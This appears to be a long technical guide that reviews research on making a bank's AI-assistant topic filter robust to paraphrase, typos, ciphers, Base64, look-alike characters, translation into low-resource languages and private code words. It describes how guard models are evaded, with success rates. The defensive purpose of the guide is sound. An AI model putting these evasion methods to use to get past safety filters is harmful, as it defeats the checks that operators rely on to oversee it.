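Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrases to train the guards. For each set of n paraphrases, they calculated one shared target p̂ and trained the guard to bring every score p_i closer to it by minimising the average distance:

L = (1/n) × Σ |p_i − p̂|

The results depend heavily on the target score used in training. Suppose five versions of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90. The mean is 0.37, raised by the one version that the guard wrongly scored as safe. Training towards the mean gave some of the lowest flip rates, but it did so by raising scores until the guards rated almost everything safe, and accuracy fell slightly. Training towards the median had a similar problem.

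In the researchers' own method, the target depends on how the scores are skewed. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, here 0.22. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. The method measures skew on the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the raw scores. A bank whose scores rise with the likelihood of tax advice would have to reverse these directions.

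This training reduced the average flip rate across the six guards by about 58%. Accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose by one to three points for five of them and hardly changed for the sixth. But a guard can be consistent and still be inaccurate. The smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate after training, 7%, but its accuracy was only 49%, about the same as chance.

The method needs no human labels, so if a guard misjudges most versions of an answer, the method can't correct it and will only make it wrong more consistently. The bank already has labels for its original questions, so it could also give each checked paraphrase the label of its original and use those pairs for ordinary supervised training.

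Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on answers rewritten as legalese, pirate talk, melodrama and Shakespearean English, to see whether the guards had merely learned the style of the training paraphrases. After training, flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guards, from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 3 8B. But flips among confidently safe answers rose for three of them, from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. A bank that trains its filter this way should check for new false alarms on unusual but harmless messages.

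The training also affected calibration, the match between a classifier's scores and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated classifier, verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in band m and n is the total. The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 40%, but the largest in its detailed results is about 35%, for Llama Guard 3 1B. ShieldGemma improved by roughly 10%. Both Granite Guardian models got worse, and the error of the smaller one nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.089. The Granite models were the best calibrated beforehand, so the benefit seems limited to guards that start out badly overconfident.

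Temperature scaling is a simpler way to improve calibration. It divides the log-odds of every score by a constant T. Combined with the paraphrase training, it cut the error of the two Llama Guard models by more than half. It can't remove a flip, because it keeps scores in the same order and on the same side of 0.5. If the bank uses a threshold other than 0.5, it must rescale that too. At T = 2, a score of 0.86 becomes 0.71 and a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.67. A filter that kept its threshold at 0.80 would now let the message through.

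### Typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled wording

Pinneri and Louizos studied natural variation in answers. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, altered users' prompts in ways meant to hide their content. They tested 15 models: 13 guard models and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general model, with different instructions. Each model judged 100 plainly unsafe English prompts before and after alteration.

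The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that the models missed. When an alteration had several variants, the attacker could pick the most effective one for each prompt.

| Alteration | Variants | Llama Guard 3 8B | Median of all 15 models | Range for the four Granite Guardian models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | 3% | 0–1% |
| Typos in keywords | 5 | 20% | 39% | 0–5% |
| Disguised keywords, such as words without vowels | 6 | 32% | 51% | 0–7% |
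| Ciphers | 3 | 100% | 100% | 43–100% |
| Veiled expressions, such as euphemisms and hints | 1 | 32% | 34% | 3–9% |

Veiled expressions are closest to paraphrase, and the table understates their relative success because they had one attempt per prompt, while typos had five. No single kind of typo got more than 13% of the prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, and no single disguise more than 22%. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the veiled versions by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. A bank that relies only on machine-written paraphrases may therefore miss the most effective ones.

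The Granite Guardian models look far more robust, but they also wrongly flag many safe prompts when the spelling is altered. Of 100 safe prompts, they flagged between 7% and 62% when typos were added, depending on the model and the kind of typo, and at least 92% when look-alike characters replaced letters. They seem to have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of danger. Customers rarely disguise their words, but they often make typos, and correcting the spelling before classification may prevent some of these false flags. The study didn't test safe veiled prompts, so it can't show whether the models recognized what the harmful ones hinted at or just flagged any veiled wording.

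When the attacker could choose among a letter-substitution cipher, Morse code and numeric character codes, 12 of the 15 models missed all 100 prompts. The other three missed 43%, 50% and 89%, but all three also flagged nearly every safe prompt in Morse or numeric codes, so they were evidently reacting to the encoding and not to the message. A model that cannot read a cipher can only block all text written in it or let it all through, unless another program decodes the text first.

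The study's prompts were so blatant that Bassani and Sanchez expect worse results on subtler ones.

### Why guards for AI agents barely moved

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results of October 2026 look much better. They tested 19 guards for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, for instance by sending an email or making a payment. The guards decide whether to allow each action before the agent takes it. The researchers reworded the user's request in English in six ways: typing errors, four styles written by a language model, and one version written by a person. Averaged over all six, each general-purpose model changed its verdict at most 1.4 points more often than after the placebo. Among the guards built specially for agents, the figure was 1.8 points for AgentDoG and 3.5 for ShieldAgent.

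Much of the difference probably comes from the task. These guards judged an action that stayed the same while the request changed, so they could often reach the right verdict without relying on the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, changed no verdicts under any rewording, but it also gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers withheld the request. Its stability therefore doesn't show how well it would judge a reworded text. The bank's filter has little to judge besides the customer's message, so the bank shouldn't expect a figure as low as 1.4 points.

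The guards were also newer. Most of those in the earlier two studies were small models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may handle unusual wording better, but age alone doesn't determine how well they do. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, gave eight automatic judges the same 300 harmful replies with and without an added sentence. A preface that presented the reply as course material flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts to safe. No added sentence flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, a smaller share than changed between repeated runs.

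Nearly all of the flips by Llama Guard 4, the weaker guard, persisted over three repeats, so running it again would not have helped. Better instructions can help, at least for some models. GPT-4o-mini, another of the judges, wrongly cleared 19.9% of the harmful replies it had previously caught once a token refusal was placed in front of them. Shorter instructions that told it to judge only the usable harmful content cut this to 1.7%. The original instructions had also warned against judging by tone, so a warning in the bank's written policy is worth trying but needs testing before the bank relies on it.

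Demirkiran and Ernstberger used ordinary rewordings and did not search for versions that would fool the guard. A search can be far more effective. Bassani and Sanchez used the guard's own internals to search automatically for meaningless text to add to a prompt, and a single added token hid unsafe prompts 44.5% of the time on average. The extra spaces in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's placebo are just as meaningless, but they changed fewer than 5% of verdicts for most guards.

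Searching has a cost for the attacker, because a rewording may evade the filter by losing the original request. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) allows for this when it scores a rewriting strategy. For each text, it multiplies b, which is 1 if the rewrite gets past moderation and 0 if not, by c, the degree to which the harmful intent remains recognisable:

Score = average of (b × c)

A rewrite that passes because it has become harmless therefore earns almost nothing.

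Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *GuardrailAgent*. Their defence first compares a prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks, then has a language model check it for known attack strategies. To test it, they had another model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, stopping when the similarity score fell below the threshold or after 20 rounds. This got 16.1% of the prompts past the similarity filter and 3.3% past both checks. Only 1.4% drew a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% without rewording. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms damaged the features that made the jailbreaks work.

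The bank can't count on the same protection. Those attackers optimised only against the first check, and a jailbreak often depends on its exact wording. A plain tax question doesn't, so the assistant can answer the question about the spare room as easily as the one about the home office. An adversarial test for the bank should let a tester see each verdict and keep rewording the question, and should count an attempt as a success only when the assistant gives tax advice.

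## Testing across languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a message. If the bank's customer asks in Yoruba whether she can deduct her home office, an English word list won't match anything, and any other filter must be able to process some Yoruba to classify the question as tax-related. The assistant may still process Yoruba well enough to answer.

### Why filters do worse in some languages

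The most obvious reason is a shortage of training text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, counts about 428 million German documents and 280,000 Amharic ones in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. Labelled examples of forbidden messages are even scarcer, so a guard model may have learned some Amharic without being trained on any Amharic examples of what it should block.

Models also split some languages into more tokens than others. In Hindi, for example, many vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant, and *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) traces much of the fragmentation to a step that splits the text before the tokenizer runs. The defect affects scripts of this kind, as well as Arabic and Hebrew written with vowel marks, but not Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. Collecting more text doesn't fix it, even though it looks like a shortage of data.

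Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, compared accuracy with fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

F = tokens / words

One study gave language models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects, accuracy tended to be lower where fertility (the average number of tokens per word) was higher, though only 12 of these links stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with a drop of 8 to 18.5 points in accuracy. Scarce training data may explain part of this, because it can both lower accuracy and make tokenizers split words into more tokens. The study did not test guards, but higher fertility means that fewer words fit in a filter that reads a fixed number of tokens.

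Developers also tend to write their policies and tests in English. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, point out that translating an English test set often loses expressions specific to one language or culture. A German customer might ask the bank about her *Pendlerpauschale*, a tax allowance for commuting. The word doesn't resemble "tax", and a translated English test set is unlikely to include it.

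Translation, like any disguise, works only if the model understands the message better than the guard protecting it does. Showing this gap directly would require testing both on the same messages. The studies below test one or the other, but they suggest that small guards lose more performance in rare languages than large guards do.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79% (cited in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026).

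Translation alone now works far less well. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, sent 47 harmful requests to commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu. English still had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were too small to be reliable with so few requests.

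Longer conversations succeeded much more often, including in English. When the researchers replayed machine-translated conversations, 45.7% of those in isiXhosa and 49.1% of those in isiZulu ended in a harmful answer. When native speakers corrected the translations and continued the conversations themselves, the rates rose to 58.0% and 61.7%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had made the automated attempts less successful. The models often produced gibberish in these two languages, which supports that conclusion.

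Translation can't fully explain the increase, because the success rate of English conversations, which needed no translation, rose even more, from 72.7% to 88.1%. People could adapt to each answer, while the replayed conversations were fixed. Skill also mattered. The success rates of the three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a second study from May 2026, questions whether English is always the safest language. The researchers sent 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations and collected ten answers to each. They found 22 configurations more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. This result is limited because the 61 configurations are 16 models run at different randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 belong to the Grok family. GPT models often did worst in Swahili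 or Javanese. On a second set of prompts, however, 22 of 53 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, this time including eight from the GPT family.

A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues tested Grok for this and found that it failed to understand in 2.2% of cases. After they corrected for this, English was still six to nine points worse than the low-resource languages.

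To separate the possible causes of a failure, they borrowed a formula from exam scoring:

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

In the first bracket, θ_j is the general safety of model j, and δ_jL adjusts it for language L. In the second, β_i is how hard prompt i is to handle safely in English, γ_L is how much harder language L makes every prompt, and τ_iL is any difficulty left over for that prompt in that language. The factor α_i sets how sharply prompt i separates safe models from unsafe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

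Someone should inspect any item with a large τ. Some of these items turned out to be translation errors, such as "hot-wire a car" rendered as "warm a car". Others were translated accurately but referred to something unfamiliar to the language's speakers. The bank can make the same check without fitting a model. In each language where the filter handles most questions correctly, the bank can look for questions that fail there but do well in other languages.

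Both May studies measure the models' own answers, not the decisions of a separate classifier. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a testing exercise that found non-English safeguards slightly behind English ones, also measures the models' answers. The bank can't determine whether its tax filter can read isiZulu from the fact that a model now refuses harmful requests in that language.

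### LinguaGuardBench

Demirkiran and Ernstberger did test guards in their October 2026 study. Besides the English rewordings, which barely changed the guards' verdicts, they translated the user's requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The resulting benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 fixed steps from recorded runs of AI agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. Of these steps, 868 are safe and 352 are unsafe.

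As in the paraphrase test, only the request changes, so a changed verdict must come from the new language or from noise, which the placebo again measures. The researchers tested the same 19 guards, but not every guard in every language.

ShieldAgent again moved the most. With the requests in Swahili it changed 12.1% of its verdicts, compared with 1.6% after the placebo:

12.1% − 1.6% = 10.5 percentage points

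That is about 148 changed verdicts out of 1,220, of which noise would account for about 20. Yet ShieldAgent did not get worse, since its false-positive rate fell from 43.8% to 38.5% and its recall barely changed, from 91.8% to 91.2%. These rates imply that roughly 98 verdicts switched from block to allow and 50 from allow to block. A flip rate shows that language affects a guard's verdicts, but the bank also needs recall and the false-positive rate in each language to know whether the effect is harmful.

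The effect was larger in rarer languages. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training, whose number is a rough measure of its size), the average flip rate above the placebo was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Guards built for agents showed a larger effect than general models of similar size, probably because their developers trained and tested them in English.

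Size also made a difference to the kind of error. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when the request was in Amharic.

| Guard | Parameters | Change in false-positive rate | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 30 billion | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27 billion | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 12 billion | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 9 billion | −1.4 | −7.4 |
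| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Safiron | 8 billion | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| TS-Guard | 7.6 billion | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 7 billion | −3.8 | +1.7 |

Across all five languages, statistically significant losses of recall occurred only in guards below 10 billion parameters, not in those of 12 billion or more. The larger open guards tended to block more safe actions instead, which annoys users but lets no extra attacks through. This split by size is only a tendency, since TS-Guard is small but also mostly over-blocked safe actions.

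Error rates barely changed for frontier guards, the most capable commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in either error rate, and GLM 5.2's only significant change was a 1.1-point fall in false positives in French. But the study offers little evidence on how well frontier models read Swahili and Amharic, the two rarest languages. Claude and GLM weren't tested in either language. Gemini was tested in both, but its verdicts don't depend on the request.

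Averages also hide large differences between requests. With one Turkish request for a hotel in Paris, the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. Long requests that listed several tasks caused similar increases in other guards, so the bank should include some long messages in each language, even if most customers write short ones.

### When the filter has to judge the translated text

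LinguaGuardBench probably understates the problem for the bank, whose filter has no unchanged action to fall back on.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on whole conversations in ten African languages, including Yoruba. Experts from six African countries wrote questions, which language models turned into policies and into conversations that either followed or broke those policies. The table gives F1 scores (precision and recall combined) out of 100. The last two rows show general-purpose models used as guards.

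| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

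Even the best models lost more than ten points when the conversation was not in English. Translating the policy as well usually lowered scores further, so a bank with a policy-following guard should try leaving the policy in English. However, DynaGuard, another policy-following guard, scored higher with the translated policy. The first three guards in the table have fixed categories and cannot apply a new policy, which partly explains their low scores even in English.

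A single score can hide whether a classifier flags too much or too little. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards keep their precision high outside English by flagging very little. On one multilingual set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 was right about 95% of the messages it flagged but caught only 29% of the unsafe ones. Sabadin and colleagues warn that false-positive rates can mislead in the same way. A filter that can't process a language may raise few false alarms in it, so if a report gives only false-positive rates, the speakers the filter serves worst can appear to be the best treated.

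They also tested five open moderation systems on hate speech in eleven languages, using pairs of messages that look alike but differ in whether they attack anyone. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The bank may have customers who write Hindi this way or mix it with English, and a test set in standard Hindi would miss their messages.

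Some guards might only need a different threshold for each language. If Turkish tax questions score 0.08 lower than English ones on average, the bank could lower the Turkish threshold from 0.80 to 0.72. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest per-language thresholds but did not test them. Such thresholds can work only if the guard still scores most forbidden messages above most permitted ones in that language, so they won't help where it performs near chance.

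### How bad translations flatter a filter

The bank can reuse the labelled messages it wrote for the paraphrase test, but it needs good translations. Suppose it machine-translates 100 forbidden questions into isiZulu, and 30 come out so garbled that they no longer ask for tax advice. The filter blocks 40 of the 70 intact questions, and the assistant gives tax advice in response to the other 30. The garbled questions produce no tax advice, so the bank counts 30 successful attempts out of 100 and concludes that it stops 70%. For questions that a real isiZulu speaker might ask, it stops 40 out of 70, or 57%.

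A test of the classifier alone can err in the opposite direction. If translation garbles a question so that it no longer concerns tax, and the filter rightly passes it, the bank will record a miss. Either way, someone has to check that the translation still fits its label.

A common way to check a translation is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. *CultureGuard* (2025) does this for its training data, testing whether the original and the back-translation get the same safety label. For LinguaGuardBench, the check revealed that "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner" in Amharic. But the second translation can add errors or hide awkward wording that would puzzle a native speaker, so back-translation can't replace review by a native speaker.

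Discarding bad translations may have made the scores in the table somewhat too high. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only 144 of 317 Yoruba test items and 98 of 388 in Igbo, and dropped Tumbuka altogether. They were right to remove items whose labels could no longer be trusted, but the remaining messages are those the translation system handled well, and these may also be easier for guards to classify.

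Testing on translated text can also favour a guard that was trained on translated text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on translations of English safety data and tested on a collection in 17 languages that also consists partly of translated English. The paper regards this as a real test of unfamiliar material because the source texts and translation methods differ. That is correct, but the test can't fully show how the guard handles text originally written in German, for example. The bank should ask native speakers to write some questions from scratch, given only the rule and the kind of advice a customer might want.

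It should also expect some differences between languages by chance. Suppose a filter's true recall is 90% in each of eleven languages, and the bank tests it with 100 forbidden messages per language. The standard error of each result is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 percentage points

With eleven such results, the best and worst will typically differ by nine or ten points even if the filter treats every language equally. Sabadin and colleagues make this point about the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, but still want evaluators to report it. Evaluators can address the problem by testing more messages per language or by retesting the language that came last.

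### Translating first, training on more languages or buying a stronger guard

**Translating first** lets the bank keep its English classifier. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a filter for 132 languages. One program detects the language, a translation model turns the message into English, and a small guard model writes out its reasoning and a verdict. The whole system has 3.7 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama Guard 3 8B, so running it need not be expensive. But each non-English message passes through two models in turn, which adds delay.

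X-Guard classified 97.2% of English test items correctly, but only 70.4% of those across the 132 languages. Recall dropped from 96% to 65%, and the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 23%. Because 55% of the multilingual items were unsafe, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 55%. Upadhayay and Behzadan trace the low scores in several languages to bad translations.

X-Guard's results were uneven even in major languages. It beat Llama Guard 3 8B in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai but did worse in Italian, Spanish and French, trailing by 17 points in French. It did better than Llama Guard on prompts that mixed several languages, classifying 83% correctly compared with 62%, probably because it translates them piece by piece.

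*Translate, then Detect* gives a fairer idea of when translating first helps, because it compares many translators and classifiers at detecting toxic language in comments that people wrote in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and classifier beat the best ready-made classifier in 13 of 16 languages, but it beat classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test in only three of seven. The benefit was smaller in languages with poorer translation and less available text, which are the languages where the bank's filter is likely to need translation most.

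Language models used as translators sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. A bank translating tax questions is unlikely to run into this, but a filter for hazardous subjects might, so it needs a rule for messages that come back untranslated. Classifying both the original and the translation, and blocking the message if either looks forbidden, protects against some translation errors, but a false alarm on either version will then block a harmless message.

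**Training on more languages** shifts most of the work to the start. The developer must collect and check examples in each language, but the finished classifier needs no translator and adds no delay. Translated examples are easy to produce in bulk, and Upadhayay and Behzadan produced five million to train their translation model. Writing examples directly in each language takes more care. Zhao and colleagues generated 31,000 training examples this way for 13 language settings, working from local regulations. They hired native speakers to check samples, who agreed with 81.6% of the labels on average.

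The main risk is a language outside the training set. CultureGuard was trained on several languages but none from Africa, and its score fell by almost 20 points on the African conversations. PolyGuard, also multilingual, did not lose any points, but its English score was so low that this is not very reassuring. A bank that retrains its filter on more languages should therefore also repeat the English test.

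**A stronger guard** requires no new data, but the bank pays for the larger model on every message, and customers may have to wait longer. In LinguaGuardBench, the larger guards did not lose recall. But DeepSeek-3.1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 15 points on African-language conversations, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one when the policy was translated too. So the bank has to test the particular model in the particular language, even if the model is large.

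For most banks, the best approach depends on which languages they serve. If customers write in English, German and Turkish, a classifier trained and tested on those three is probably the best option. The assistant can reply to messages in any other language by saying that it doesn't support that language, which takes little work and removes most of the benefit of translating a forbidden question. However, this turns away some honest customers, and a language detector may fail on very short or mixed-language messages. A bank that wants to serve those customers can translate their messages first and use a stronger guard for the languages in which its tests show that translation fails.

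## Testing against ciphers and other encodings

An encoding writes the same message in different symbols. The bank's customer could send her question about the home office in a letter cipher, in Morse code or in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data with 64 plain characters. The encoded text wouldn't match anything on a word list, and an embedding filter would be unlikely to place it near the topic of tax.

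Like any disguise, an encoding works only if the assistant can read the message and the filter can't, so a test has to measure both. Suppose the filter misses 98% of the questions in cipher A, but the assistant can decode only 5% of them. In cipher B, the filter misses only 30%, but the assistant can decode 95%. If misses and decoding are independent:

Share at risk = share the filter misses × share the assistant can read

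Cipher A: 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 5%

Cipher B: 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 29%

A test of the filter alone would rank cipher A as the bigger problem. To measure how well the assistant can decode each cipher, the bank can send it harmless encoded messages and ask it to restate them in plain English.

The set of ciphers the assistant can decode changes whenever the bank upgrades it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. If the bank installs a better assistant but keeps its old filter, the filter may become easier to bypass, so the bank should repeat the test after every upgrade.

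In 2023 and 2024, Wei, Yuan and their colleagues showed that encoding a harmful request could get it past the safety training of leading chat models. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* describes a newer attack of this kind, which Adversa AI researchers reported to xAI, Grok's developer, in June 2026.

### What guard models can read

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, gave two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, 100 harmful prompts in each of 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 in any genuine cipher, which fits the near-total misses the Joint Research Centre found. Both blocked most prompts that used look-alike letters or had invisible characters between the letters. But with full-width letters (the wide Latin letters found in East Asian fonts), Llama Guard blocked 85 prompts and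 WildGuard blocked none, so a good result for one guard is weak evidence that another will do well.

A guard can miss an encoded prompt because it doesn't recover the meaning, or because it recovers the meaning but still returns "safe". To tell these apart, the researchers trained a probe on each guard's activations for plain prompts, then applied it to the activations for encoded ones. With invisible characters, about 8 of 100 harmful prompts passed Llama Guard even though the probe classified them as harmful. For WildGuard, the figure was about 7. Further training might fix those misses. If a guard can't decode a cipher at all, training it on more labelled verdicts is unlikely to help, and the builder needs a separate program to decode the text.

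Such probes need careful checking because they can pick up surface features of the text. This probably happened in the first analysis, which suggested that Llama Guard recognised 77 of 100 harmful prompts in a letter-shift cipher but blocked none of them. The language model on which Llama Guard is based could not decode that cipher at all.

Newer guards also perform poorly on encoded attacks. *TRACE* (2026) tested guards on attacks that used Base64 and letter-shift ciphers. Two versions of Qwen3Guard scored zero when they judged the reasoning that the attacked models wrote before answering.

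### Three kinds of encoding

It helps to sort encodings by what the defender can do about them.

| Kind | What changes | Defender's remedy | Harmless text that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reversible encoding | A public rule rewrites the whole text | Decode it, then classify | Images and keys inside code, long web addresses, data files |
| Altered characters | Look-alike letters replace ordinary ones, or invisible characters separate them | Normalise the text, then classify | Other scripts, emoji, mathematical symbols |
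| Private convention | The user and the model agree on new meanings during the conversation | Classify the message together with the conversation | Abbreviations, nicknames, word games |

**Standard encodings** are the easiest to handle because the defender can reverse them using public rules. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built an embedding filter that caught every harmful Base64 prompt in their test after a program had decoded it. They explain that without decoding, encoded prompts have embeddings similar to those of harmless ones.

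*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a similar program in front of Llama Guard. The program first tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. Otherwise, it shifts the alphabet one letter at a time until a language detector identifies the result as English. The detection rate rose from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64 and from 4.84% to 84.91% for letter-shift ciphers.

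Those figures also include the effect of fine-tuning the guard. Across ten types of attack, most of which were not encodings, Llama Guard alone caught 57.65%. Adding only the decoder raised this to 76.23%, adding only the fine-tuning raised it to 92.31%, and adding both raised it to 94.05%. The small gain from adding the decoder to the fine-tuned guard may understate the decoder's value, because the fine-tuning used examples of the same ten attacks that appeared in the test, all labelled unsafe. The guard could have learned to flag the disguise regardless of the message inside. It needs the decoded message to let harmless encoded text through.

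Decoding also adds little delay. It added 37.7 milliseconds to the 333 that the guard already took, and trying the alphabet shifts took up nearly all of the added time. Decoding Base64 alone took 0.2 milliseconds.

**Altered characters** call for normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same text into one. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts, allows "é" to be either a single character or an "e" followed by an accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines procedures that give equivalent strings like these a single representation. The procedures don't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters that look alike, so the builder also needs a table of look-alikes.

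*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, normalises text by replacing look-alike characters using a table, simplifying quotation marks and dashes, stripping accents and other combining marks, deleting invisible formatting characters and finally collapsing repeated spaces. Its developers got better protection by normalising text only when the classifier was in use. Normalising the training data as well removed the altered examples the classifier could have learned from.

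Six kinds of alteration changed 8.7% of the verdicts of *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier. Normalisation cut this to 3.0% and eliminated the changes caused by look-alike letters. However, the developers generated the alterations themselves, from families that the normalisation program could undo, whereas an attacker would look for one that it can't. The program also turns digits that stand in for letters back into letters, but leaves web addresses, email addresses and real numbers alone. The bank would need the same exception for account numbers.

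**Private conventions** can't be decoded with a publicly known rule. Suppose a customer and the assistant have agreed to call her income tax "the garden". A filter can't tell that a reply about how much of the garden she may clear concerns tax unless it can also read the agreement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that attackers used innocuous names, metaphors and riddles to hide answers from a filter that read only the output. An exchange classifier is more likely to catch such answers because it reads them together with the message that set up the convention. If that message came earlier in the conversation, the classifier's input must still include it.

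A probe on the guarded model is another option, since the model has to work out what "the garden" means before it can answer. The evidence comes from fine-tuning services, where customers can teach a model a new cipher by training it on their own examples. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), probes detected harmful encoded requests with over 99% accuracy and low to moderate false-positive rates, including in ciphers missing from the probes' training data. The results may not carry over to an ordinary conversation, in which the model has had no training on the cipher. The researchers also had to drop two stronger ciphers because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them even after training.

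### Normalise, decode and classify again

The order of these steps matters, as software engineers know from other kinds of filter. MITRE's *Incorrect Behavior Order* describes the error of validating an input before converting it to standard form. The check then runs on one version of the text and the program uses another. For the bank, the right order is:

1. Keep the original message and make a normalised copy, recording which characters the program removed or replaced.
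2. Find any stretch that follows a standard encoding and decode it.
3. Classify the original, the normalised copy and the decoded text, each with the conversation so far, and block the message if any version asks for tax advice.
4. If the decoded text contains another encoding, decode that too and classify again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. If a stretch is still unreadable, treat that as a warning sign in its own right.

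The same steps apply to the assistant's answer, because a customer can ask a question in plain English and request the reply in code.

Step 4 seems to conflict with standard security advice. GCVE's *CWE-180* warns developers not to decode the same input twice, while *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments by AI agents, recommends decoding repeatedly until nothing changes. A second round of decoding may expose something after the check has finished, but classifying after every round avoids this. One round isn't enough because a language model can keep decoding by itself. The payments study did not test text with several layers of encoding. Without a decoder, its input scanner missed even plain Base64 and URL encoding, though it caught look-alike, invisible and full-width characters.

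The record from step 1 is useful even when the classifier finds nothing. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the normalised text and raising an alert if normalisation removed control or formatting characters. The alert should depend on how many of these characters there are and where they appear. A few may come from text copied off a web page, but a bank customer rarely has a reason to put fifty invisible characters into a question.

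No set of decoders covers every cipher, and a theoretical result rules out a much faster filter that catches every disguised prompt, so unreadable text needs its own rule. Instead of trying to decode such a message, the bank's assistant could ask the customer to rewrite it in plain language. An honest customer loses a few seconds, and the assistant never works on text that the filter couldn't check. The filter has to enforce this rule before the assistant sees the message, because the assistant may not follow an instruction in the system prompt.

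### False alarms on code, data and other scripts

A filter that blocked every encoded message would score 100% on a test containing only forbidden ones. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four chat models harmful and harmless requests on matching themes, in plain text and in look-alike letters. When the requests were in look-alike letters, the models seemed about equally safe because they refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful ones, but they also refused between 30% and 99% of the harmless ones.

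The researchers measure the difference as a harm gap:

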